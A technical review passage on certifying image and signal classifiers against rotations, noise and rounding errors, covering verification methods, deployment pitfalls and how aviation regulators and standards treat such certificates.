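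GeoRobust is more convincing as an attack, because every error it finds is real. Wang and colleagues ran it on 18 ImageNet models, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. The attack reduced the accuracy of the best model, a large BEiT transformer, from 85.6% to 65.6%, and that of a ResNet34 from 64.4% to 10.6%. Models can rank differently in the "verified" column, which is an estimate. A ResNet50 had higher accuracy under attack than a wider version (54.0% against 49.4%) but a lower "verified" accuracy (31.1% against 40.0%).

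Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, developed a related method, H²V. It runs a space-filling curve through the parameter range, turning a search over several parameters into a search along one line. Because it also estimates how fast the margin can change, it can settle on a local minimum and report a false result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and identify conditions under which the method is provably sound. They found no false results on a large set of benchmarks, including one designed to expose unsound verifiers, and applied H²V to ResNet152, vision transformers and video classifiers.

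### Failure rates for random parameters

In the example above, the network fails over 0.02 of 20 degrees. If the angle is random and every value is equally likely, the failure rate is 0.1%. Different checks give very different results for this one picture:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 random angles | Misses the error 90% of the time |
| Grid in steps of 0.1 degrees | Misses the error |
| Grid in steps of 0.01 degrees | Finds the error |
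| Requirement of 99.5% correct over random angles | The network meets it |
| Certificate for every angle | Impossible |

If every picture in a test set had one such gap, accuracy under random rotation would be 99.9% and worst-case accuracy would be 0%. Accuracy under random rotation is the relevant figure if the angle varies by chance and rare errors are tolerable. Worst-case accuracy matters if someone can choose the angle, or if a camera can stay at an angle inside the gap, such as 2.35 degrees.

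CC-Cert estimates this failure rate. Let d be half the difference between the two highest class probabilities, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The label can't change while Z is below d. For any positive t,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td).

The program replaces the expected value E with an average over 200 random transformations and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It does this 30 times, keeps the highest bound and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

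Suppose the two highest probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so d is 0.3, and Z is 0.05 in all 6,000 samples. With t = 100, the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Without further assumptions, 6,000 samples can't support a bound anywhere near this small. If the network failed at one angle in 10,000, there would be a 55% chance that none of the samples included a failure, and the program would then report the same bound.

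Pautov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about equal to its mean. If Z is 0.5 at the rare failures, the standard deviation is about 100 times the mean, and their theorem shows only that the chance that the bound is too low is less than 99.4%. Without the assumption, 6,000 samples with no failures give 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.12%. Showing that it is below 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 69,000 such samples.

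Some of the failure bounds that Pautov and colleagues report may be too low. In their tests of combined scaling and brightness changes, 10.4% of images had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only 10.2% passed the coarse grid. For an MNIST network, the shares were 13.4% and 13.0%. Each test used 500 images, so across the two tests the grid found an error on at least three images with bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. Either the grid included combinations that the random sampling could not produce, or the bounds were too low. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), which uses CC-Cert, warns that too low an estimate could lead to false certification. Pautov and colleagues leave the worst case to future work.

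Conformal inference, a more recent approach, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A program draws random inputs, calculates a score for each, and uses one of the highest scores as an upper limit on the scores of new inputs. If the limit is the highest of 6,905 scores, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of new scores will be no higher.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply this to networks that label every pixel of an image. They enclose the sampled outputs in one convex shape and use conformal inference to decide how far to enlarge it, which gives a single guarantee for the whole image. Separate guarantees for each pixel would be useless, because an error probability of 0.001 for each of 10,000 pixels adds up to more than 1. Their tests used weighted noise images, not rotations, but the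 reasoning requires only random samples, so it would also work for random angles. The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the samples, and a camera mounted at a slight tilt produces a different one.

### Published results side by side

Few publications give all three accuracies for one classifier and one range. For the five tests below, a reader can find all three or work them out:

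| Test | Classifier | Inputs | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° (Balunović and colleagues) | One network | 100 | 74% | 66% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° (Li and colleagues) | Vote, central disc only | 500 | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, shifts up to 100 pixels (Li and colleagues) | Vote, mirrored padding | 500 | 72.6% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
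| Simulated room, camera 10 cm nearer or further (Hu and colleagues) | Vote over camera positions | 120 | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Speech, one count moved by 5 ms (Dikmen) | One network | 100 | 84% | 71% | 71% |

The gap in each row is how much remains unknown about that row's classifier. The speech result is exact because Dikmen tried every move. The ImageNet shifts have the largest gap, at 19 points. They are whole-pixel shifts, so checking all of the roughly 31,400 possibilities would settle whether the classifier is robust on each image, but each shift needs its own vote.

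The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ. Even the two CIFAR-10 rotation tests use different networks and test images and keep different parts of the picture, and one certifies a single run while the other certifies a vote. The small samples also add a margin of error of about nine points for 100 images and four for 500. Some attacks are stronger than others, so a smaller gap may only reflect a stronger attack.

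Some differences are easy to overlook. DeepG's result for CIFAR-10 appears as 87.8% in one publication and 65% in another, because the first is a percentage of correctly classified images only. For a ResNet50 under the same stated ranges, Wang and colleagues report 74% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy on the grid in one set of results, and 78.4% clean accuracy and 54.0% accuracy under attack in the other. Their printed formula also applies the scale factor to the cosines but not the sines, so a nominal rotation of 20 degrees with a scale factor of 1.1 is really 18.3 degrees with a factor of 1.09.

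Loading a network's published weights may not reproduce its published accuracy. When Wang and colleagues loaded the TSS network for ImageNet rotations, they measured a clean accuracy of 20.8% instead of the published 46.2%, and left the network out of their comparison. Anyone comparing two methods should therefore reproduce the clean accuracy first, then run both methods on the same network, images and range.

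## What a certificate covers once the system is running

Certified accuracy describes one network on one set of test inputs. A deployed system receives new inputs, preprocesses them, computes with rounded numbers, and often returns more than one label. Any of these differences can mean that the proof doesn't cover the deployed system.

### From a test set to future inputs

Suppose a method certifies 98 of 100 randomly chosen test images. The share that it could certify among all such images may be lower, because the sample may have been lucky. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the share p at which a result this good would have a probability of only 5%:

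p¹⁰⁰ + 100 · p⁹⁹ · (1 − p) + 4,950 · p⁹⁸ · (1 − p)² = 0.05.

The solution is about 0.938, so the test supports a claim of at least 93.8%, not 98%. For the CIFAR-10 rotation result of 65 in 100, the lower limit is about 56%. Testing more images brings the limit closer to the observed rate. With 9,800 certified out of 10,000, it is just above 97.7%.

The calculation assumes that the test images are independent draws from the same source as future inputs. Video frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten thousand frames from ten drives may contain little more information than ten separate pictures. A limit calculated from summer images also does not cover winter, because the winter inputs come from a different source.

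Probabilistic certificates add another source of error. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) follows the usual practice of allowing an error probability of 0.001 per certificate. That is harmless for a test set, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces a million in about nine hours. A system that certified every picture could issue up to 1,000 wrong certificates on average. A wrong certificate does not necessarily mean a wrong label, since the label may be stable anyway.

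Making this error much less likely reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the earlier brightness example, with noise of 0.2 and 1,000 unanimous samples, the radius was 0.49 with a permitted error probability of one in a thousand. It falls to 0.44 at one in a million and 0.41 at one in a billion. At one in a billion, the chance of any wrong certificate among a million frames is at most 0.001.

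### Preprocessing at a particle accelerator

Most proofs start from the numbers that enter the network, but a deployed system usually computes those numbers from a raw signal. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, by Xaver Fink and colleagues, examines such a system at CERN. Bent crystals in the Large Hadron Collider steer stray particles into an absorber, but only when the crystals are within a small range of angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate a crystal while two monitors record beam losses. A convolutional network classifies each window of the two recordings as showing full alignment, a weaker partial effect or neither.

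Before passing a window to the network, the software subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then adds zeros at the front until the window has 630 readings. Because of the normalization, a constant offset can't affect the result, but a change in one reading alters every normalized value in its channel.

Normalizing readings by their own mean and standard deviation is hard for a verifier to bound tightly. Suppose noise can move each reading by up to 0.12 standard deviations. The mean and the standard deviation can then each move by up to the same amount. For a reading two standard deviations above the mean, plain intervals give a normalized value anywhere from (2 − 0.24)/1.12 = 1.57 to (2 + 0.24)/0.88 = 2.55. This range is about four times as wide as that of the noise, because the intervals treat the reading, the mean and the standard deviation as independent.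 Tighter bounds need special rules for the variance, the square root and the division, which standard verifiers may lack. Fink and colleagues therefore used attacks, which give no guarantee.

Attacking the normalized window directly would be a mistake. The window 1, 2, 3 becomes −1.22, 0, 1.22. If an attack changes the middle value to 0.1, the mean is no longer zero, so no signal could have produced the result. To avoid such impossible inputs, the researchers put a wrapper in front of the network. It works in four steps:

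1. The attack tool chooses numbers between −1 and 1, one shared by both channels at each moment and one for each channel separately.
2. The wrapper scales them and adds them to the raw signal. In the main test, the shared noise could reach 10% of a channel's standard deviation and the separate noise 2%.
3. It normalizes and pads the noisy signal as the deployed software does.
4. The network classifies the result, and the tool adjusts its numbers to cause an error.

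This is the same construction as Semantify-NN's extra layers. The limits on the noise come from recorded signals, not from convention.

The network had a clean accuracy of 93.9% on 296 test windows. The next table gives the share of windows for which two attack tools, Foolbox and ART, found no error. In the last column, an error counts only if it also occurs in the deployed pipeline with permitted noise.

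| Attack | Robust according to the tool | Robust after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Full wrapper, Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full wrapper, ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation held fixed, ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Changes allowed in the padding, ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| One limit for all normalized values, Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |
| The same, then masked and normalized again, Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |

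Ignoring the preprocessing made the network look far more fragile than it is, most of all in the fifth row. The last row is puzzling because, if the check works as described, every error in that row is real and the true worst-case share is at most 66.9%, well below the wrapper's 79.4%. Fink and colleagues instead treat 66.9% as an underestimate caused by a crude noise model, which would be right only if the check let through noise outside the intended limits.

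Further training on attacked windows raised the share of windows that withstood Foolbox attacks from 79.4% to 86.2%. With twice as much noise, the share rose from 39.2% to 57.8%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 94.3%.

In one recording, a single noise pattern changed the label from full alignment to partial effect throughout a targeted run of consecutive windows. A single wrong label might not matter, because operators look at a sequence of overlapping windows. Averaging neighbouring labels would not have removed this longer error, however, since the same disturbed readings appear in all of those windows. A certificate for this system would have to cover the whole scan, including the normalization of every window.

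### Proofs about real numbers and rounded computation

Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

The effect is small for honestly trained networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray attacked the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which has a computer-checked proof of soundness for exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for 32-bit networks only at l2 radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search at the radii used in practice, from 0.14 to 0.3, found no error within the certified ball of any test image.

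Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray changed the networks in a way that cancels out in exact arithmetic but makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. It refuted 7.9% of the certificates for the altered CIFAR-10 network.

The repair adds a term to the usual check. If m(x) is the margin between the two highest scores and L bounds how fast the margin can change, a certificate of radius ε now requires

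m(x) > L · ε + E,

where E bounds the rounding errors at x and everywhere else in the ball. This lowers certified accuracy:

| Dataset, 32-bit network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

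The last column replaces some worst-case estimates with measurements from a 64-bit run. The repair doesn't reduce the number of certified inputs in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certifies none in 16-bit arithmetic. A team that certifies a 32-bit network and then compresses it to 16 bits for a small processor can't reuse the original certificates. Bound propagation can lose even more certified inputs. On CIFAR-10, a DeepPoly program certified 41.26% for exact arithmetic and 3.00% after accounting for only some of the 32-bit rounding error.

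In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) consider the hardware and software that run the network. They built MNIST networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the calculations. On a graphics processor, one network classified 98.11% of images correctly when it received ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it received one at a time. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed at least two of the hidden behaviours, because the verifiers' bounds were correct for the ideal network but not for the program that would run.

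Szász and colleagues don't offer a complete fix, but they expect a practical one to need a deterministic environment and a verifier that follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding. Until such tools exist, a change of processor, library or even batch size should count as a change to the certified system. Rounding is a minor concern compared with the choice of test images when the network comes from a trusted team, but it could hide a deliberate fault in a network from an unknown supplier.

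Smoothing has a different weakness, because adding noise to a pixel and rounding the sum leaves traces of the original value in the last digits. Voráček and Hein built a base model that detects these traces. Its smoothed version certified a radius of 1.26 around a pixel of brightness 0.82, but gave the other label to a black pixel, which is only 0.82 away. A larger construction certified an l2 radius of 3 for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although every image had a counterexample within a distance of 1.

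The corrected procedure is sound and takes essentially no extra time for images with a fixed number of brightness levels. For the ordinary classifiers that were tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the uncorrected procedure. Votes over transformations need similar care, because even brightness changes don't compose exactly when each addition is rounded.

Software bugs are a more ordinary risk. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* reports soundness faults in the design and code of earlier certifiers.

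### Boxes instead of one label

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, a confidence score and a position. The software drops boxes with low scores and then applies *non-maximum suppression*, which keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily. A small change in one score can therefore remove a different box from the list.

The usual measure of a box's position is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Take a true box of 10 by 10 pixels and a predicted box whose edges can each be off by up to 1 pixel. Bounding the two areas separately gives a smallest intersection of 8 × 8 = 64 and a largest union of 12 × 12 = 144, so the IoU is at least 0.44. But no single predicted box gives both areas, and the lowest possible IoU is 0.64, for the 8-by-8 box. At the common threshold of 0.5, only this tighter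 bound proves the detection correct. *VerifIoU* (2024) introduced two ways to bound IoU from intervals for the box edges.

Verifiers still cannot handle most detectors used in practice. The detection benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and a heavily reduced version of the detector YOLO. The verifier must prove that at least one of the network's 845 raw boxes still detects the object. The proof does not cover non-maximum suppression, which runs afterwards.

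*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) describes certified defences for detection as still at an early stage. It cites a smoothing method that guarantees both boxes and classes but runs the network 2,000 times per detection, which takes 20 seconds if each run takes 10 milliseconds and they run one after another. LipSSD's own method limits how sharply most of the detector can respond to changes in its input, but proves nothing about the final boxes. On runway photographs, an attack lowered a standard detector's precision score from 96.5 to 16.0 and the limited version's from 88.8 to 67.1.

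Statistical guarantees extend further. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the range of the network's outputs under random input changes, then verifies non-maximum suppression within that range. The guarantee covers the danger that an object disappears, but it holds for a stated distribution of changes, not for the worst one. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound errors in a runway's position at a chosen risk level. For a pilot, this bound may be more useful than proof that a possibly wrong box does not move, but it depends on flights resembling the calibration data.

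### Labels for every pixel

Segmentation networks give each pixel a label, such as road or pedestrian. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies the share of pixels that stay correct under any change of l2 size ε. It uses networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, so a correct pixel with margin m has a safe radius of m/(√2 · L). A change that alters several pixels' labels must be at least as large as the square root of the sum of their squared radii.

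Suppose five correct pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.8, and ε is 0.4. Checking each pixel separately shows that four could change. Changing the first three together uses 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.14 of the available ε² = 0.16, and adding the fourth would take the total to 0.26, so at most three can change at once. The program only has to sort the pixels and add, so it certifies a street scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing.

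A certificate that covers 99% of an image's pixels can still leave out a distant pedestrian, because one percent of an image with more than a million pixels is more than 10,000 pixels. Massena and colleagues can also certify measures for a single class, such as the share of its pixels that the network misses. Hashemi and colleagues instead mark each pixel as robust, non-robust or unknown, so a user can see where the uncertainty lies, though their guarantee is probabilistic.

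### The position of an object or camera

Some systems calculate an object's *pose* (its position and orientation) from fixed points they find on it. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) converts a limit on the pose error into a separate limit for each point, which ordinary verifiers can check. The separate limits are stricter than necessary. For example, if two errors may total at most 4 pixels, limits of 2 pixels each would reject errors of 3 and 0.5 pixels, even though these total only 3.5.

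*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) checks all the points together. For images in which one local object could vary in the background, it certified far more than the separate limits did:

| Permitted error, relative scale | No error found in testing | Certified together | Certified separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
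| 0.1 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

At the strictest setting most of the gap to testing remains open, and the researchers attribute the decline to loose bounds.

A stable answer can still be wrong. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) therefore computes guaranteed bounds on the pose itself from a received image, covering all three position coordinates and all three angles. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) adds a check that the target is in the image, for scenes without clutter. Both guarantees need an accurate model of the target and camera, so a sticker on a landing sign could invalidate them.

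### Changes outside the certified family

A car's camera at dusk on a rough road may produce a picture that is darker, blurred and tilted at once. Separate certificates for brightness, blur and rotation don't cover this picture, because it belongs to none of the three families. Combining changes can eliminate certified coverage entirely, as the earlier CC-Cert test of brightness and contrast showed. The direct remedy is to certify one family with a parameter for each effect, but with input splitting, each added parameter multiplies the computation. The remedy also requires a formula for every effect, and there is no agreed formula for some, such as rain on the lens.

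Gradual change, or *drift*, is harder to notice. A lens ages, a camera slips in its mount, or a supplier replaces a sensor. The certificates for the old test images remain true, but a smaller share of new inputs may be certifiable.

A system that attempts a certificate for each input can watch for changes in its inputs without knowing any correct labels. Suppose the original test supported a certification rate of at least 93.8%, but only 900 of 1,000 well-separated new pictures receive certificates. If the rate were still 93.8%, that result would be about five standard deviations below expectation. A high rate doesn't show that the inputs are unchanged, since a failed camera sending plain grey images might get a certificate for every one.

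### Certifying each input as it arrives

A run-time check can protect the system against small l2 changes without access to the original input. The check refuses every received input that has no certificate of radius ε. If an attacker has changed the predicted label by moving the input at most ε, the ball of radius ε around the received input contains the original, which has a different predicted label, so no sound method can certify the received input.

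*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) provides a guarantee of this kind, but its method refuses some clean inputs. It also describes an earlier method with the opposite guarantee, under which every flagged input is an attack but some attacks go undetected.

A filter that accepts only certified inputs rejects every clean input the method cannot certify. With the partly measured rounding bounds, Murray's program certified 95.65% of MNIST images and 32.95% of CIFAR-10 images, whether or not their labels were correct. Used as a filter, it would reject about 4% of the MNIST images and 67% of the CIFAR-10 images.

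Interpolation prevents a rotation from being reversed exactly, so rotations need a method like that of Fischer and colleagues, which bounds every possible original image. The published times below come from different tasks and hardware, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. The last column is the distance a car travels in that time at 30 metres per second.

| Check | Coverage | Time per input | Distance |
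|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz check with rounding, CIFAR-10 | Small l2 changes | 6–14 ms | 0.2–0.4 m |
| Lipschitz check, street scenes | Small l2 changes | under 0.1 s | under 3 m |
| Super-DeepG, CIFAR-10 | Rotations of a known image | 1.9 s | 57 m |
| Bounds on possible originals, MNIST | Rotations, received image | 46 s | 1.4 km |

The fast checks cover changes that a moving camera rarely produces. The only check that covers a rotation already present in the received image is too slow for driving, but it could suit a less urgent task, such as sorting scanned documents.

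A system with a run-time check also needs rules for what later stages may assume. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which deals with attacks that cover part of a picture, separates the classifier, a warning function, and a program that certifies clean samples. A clean sample is certified if every harmful version of it would trigger a warning. If every clean sample were certified, later stages could trust any answer that came without a warning. In practice, only a trivial detector, such as one that always warns, achieves this, so the certified share measures how much of the traffic has this protection.

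The designer decides what the system does after a refusal. At CERN, an operator can repeat the scan, which uses beam time. An aircraft can abandon a landing if it has enough fuel, and a car can rely on another sensor or slow down. Keeping the last accepted answer works only briefly because the scene keeps changing.

The fallback also has to cope with long runs of refusals. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so once one is refused, the next nine probably will be too. In the MNIST rotation test, 24% of the correctly labelled digits received no certificate. At that rate, if refusals were independent, ten in a row would happen only about six times in ten million. An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to cause such a run, and the system's safety then depends on its fallback.

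## Using certificates as evidence for approving a system

Before approving an aircraft system, an authority has to decide whether the whole function is safe enough in the conditions where pilots will use it. A certificate covers only one network, one set of images and one family of transformations. An *assurance case* connects the certificate to the authority's decision. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence is enough to support the claim.

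### An assurance case for runway detection

Suppose a camera in an aircraft's nose looks ahead during landing, and a network tells the pilot whether the runway is visible. The manufacturer wants to claim that, on daylight approaches to an approved list of runways, the answer is right at least 95% of the time, even if the camera has turned by up to 2 degrees about its line of sight. Such a turn rotates the picture. The claim depends on everything in the left column:

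| What has to be true | Evidence | Role of a rotation certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the operating conditions leaves nothing important out | Flight records, judgement of pilots and engineers | None |
| The camera stays within 2 degrees | Measurements of the mount in flight | None, but the measurements set the certified range |
| The rotation formula reproduces what a turned camera records | Comparison with real pictures | None |
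| The test pictures resemble future approaches | Records of where, when and how the team took them | None |
| The answer is right at every angle for the test pictures that count as successes | Correct labels and a certificate for each picture | Direct proof |
| New pictures do about as well | A statistical calculation | Supplies the certified share |
| The aircraft's computer gives the same answers as the verified network | Comparison of the two, bounds on rounding errors | Helps only if the proof includes rounding |
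| The verifier works correctly | Tests of the tool or an independent check | None |
| A wrong answer doesn't lead to an accident | Hazard analysis, simulator trials with pilots | None |
| All of this stays true as equipment ages | Monitoring in service | A falling certification rate can serve as a warning |

Suppose the team has 3,000 test pictures, each from a different approach, and certifies 2,910 of them. With 95% confidence, the method would fail to certify at most 3.6% of future pictures of the same kind. Suppose also that the mount turns too far on 0.1% of approaches, and that the formula doesn't match the camera on 0.5%, for example because of raindrops on the lens. Adding the three rates gives an error rate of at most 4.2%, which is enough for the 95% claim if the rest of the table holds.

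A better verifier could reduce the 3.6% but not the 0.6% from the mount and the raindrops. Even if every test picture got a certificate, the team would need about 300,000 separate approaches to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 future pictures would lack a certificate.

The team could also support the claim without a certificate by photographing thousands of approaches with cameras that turn as they do in service and counting the network's errors. A certificate adds to this evidence when nobody knows how often each angle occurs, for example because a slipped mount could hold the camera at one angle for months.

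### What regulators and standards ask for

Engineers can usually trace each line of conventional aviation software to a written requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that this measure is of little use for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage. Regulators therefore need other evidence, and they haven't settled what it should be.

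The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. One objective in the guidance is a quantified bound on how well a model generalises to new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, which may include robustness guarantees. They say EASA is still exploring *formal methods*, the mathematical proof techniques that include deterministic certificates, as a means of compliance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

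The guidance also limits which systems a certificate could help approve. In aviation, each item of software or hardware has a *design assurance level*, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For now, EASA does not accept machine learning in items at level A or B, and it accepts only supervised learning that is complete before the model enters service. If the computer that runs the model changes, the applicant must analyze which evidence to renew. Given how much rounding can differ between processors, that analysis should include certificates.

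Binding European rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a third version of its guidance for comment, extending it to reinforcement learning and to automation that may run with no human present. In September, EASA (2026) summarised the whole framework in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, which includes robustness testing in the expected evidence but doesn't mention formal proof.

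The 2024 AI safety roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contains no detailed certification rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The FAA instead agrees on the evidence with each applicant, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. It has told industry that it expects requirements and evidence for six characteristics of a model. One of these is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. A transformation certificate is direct evidence of limited sensitivity, at least for the certified transformations and inputs.

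SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only supervised models that stay fixed in service, at level C or below. The objectives in the slides become stricter as the safety effect grows, but none requires formal proof. The target publication date is June 2026 in the slides and 31 December 2026 on EUROCAE's project page, *WG-114*. The FAA's main concern is that the draft concentrates on the development process and not on the finished model. Certificates would partly address this concern, because they are evidence about the trained network itself.

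Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists inputs designed to make a model fail among the threats to address, but prescribes no method of proof. The article doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws. For aviation, Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the same requirements into account in future rules, and EASA's 2025 proposal responds to this.

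Article 15 does apply directly to some other products, including many medical devices. The Act as adopted was to apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in such products and from 2 August 2026 to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to August 2028 and December 2027 respectively, at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the technical standards. A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, so a standard that described a particular robustness test or proof could make that test or proof the normal route to approval.

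ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the only document here devoted to formal methods for neural networks. It explains how to select, apply and manage these methods when assessing robustness. The standard is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to use formal proof, but it helps teams that have already decided to.

On the published descriptions, none of these documents requires a formal proof:

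| Document | Status | Position on formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, second version | Guidance | Permitted; EASA is studying it as a means of compliance |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposal | EASA's summary of the framework mentions only testing |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Permitted if the FAA agrees to it for a project |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in the 2025 slides | No requirement in the committee's slides |
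| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Recommended practice for teams that choose it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Permitted; the article prescribes no method |

### Industrial projects

Even so, several aviation companies are developing certificates. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, built Super-DeepG with runway detection during landing in mind. They rule out randomized smoothing because they need deterministic guarantees. But the certified shares they report are for standard benchmark networks and small images.

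The air-taxi company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence applied certification to an actual runway classifier, but the certified shares were low, as reported earlier. Durand and colleagues had trained the classifier without a robustness objective, and they conclude that this kind of application needs robust training.

EASA studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, in a project described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023). They used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error would not directly affect a flight. The partners applied formal methods and statistical techniques to check the data, the model's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. EASA concluded that formal methods can support several of its objectives, but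 that the tools must scale better before they suit models with many inputs. The project did not recommend a particular method.

Another Collins product, the Recommended Cruise Level function, has come closer to approval. It uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function at the low assurance level D, where the pilot makes every decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the network could satisfy existing rules, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins's initial submission covered the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. They mention no formal proof, even though exact verifiers work best on small networks.

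There seems to be no public record of an approved product that depends on a transformation certificate. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. Applicants rarely publish their full evidence, so a certificate could have contributed to an approval without outsiders knowing.

### Whether certificates are worth their price

Cullen and colleagues, in the 2025 *Position* paper mentioned earlier, argue that certification research has yet to produce something practitioners can use for security. Practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and the word "guaranteed" leads them to expect more protection than they get. A certificate also can't show whether an attacker has already changed the input, since the model may be stable around both altered and unaltered inputs.

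Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They mainly discuss robustness to small pixel changes within an ℓp ball. They argue that a model in a security-critical role must at least be robust to such changes, and that certification ends the cycle in which stronger attacks break each new defence. They also doubt that accuracy, robustness and certifiability must conflict.

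Critics and defenders disagree less about the mathematics than about what to compare a certificate with. Critics compare it with security against every way an attacker or the weather might change the input, and a ball of pixel changes covers very little of that. Defenders compare it with having no guarantee. Durand and colleagues cite Mangal and colleagues' paper while arguing that balls miss the perturbations that matter in practice, so one can accept Mangal and colleagues' case for certification without using balls.

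The minimum-requirement argument is a weaker case for proof than it looks. If a model must withstand small changes, one successful attack is enough to reject it, and finding one doesn't require a certificate. Proof is needed only to accept a model, because an attack may have failed only because it was weak. But the critics' objection then applies again, since a model can meet the minimum requirement and still fail in fog.

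This objection applies less to transformation certificates than to certificates for norm balls. A camera mount has a measurable range of movement, so an engineer can say which physical event the certificate covers. If the formula for the transformed image is accurate, the certificate covers that hazard completely, though it doesn't help against an attacker who puts a sticker on the runway.

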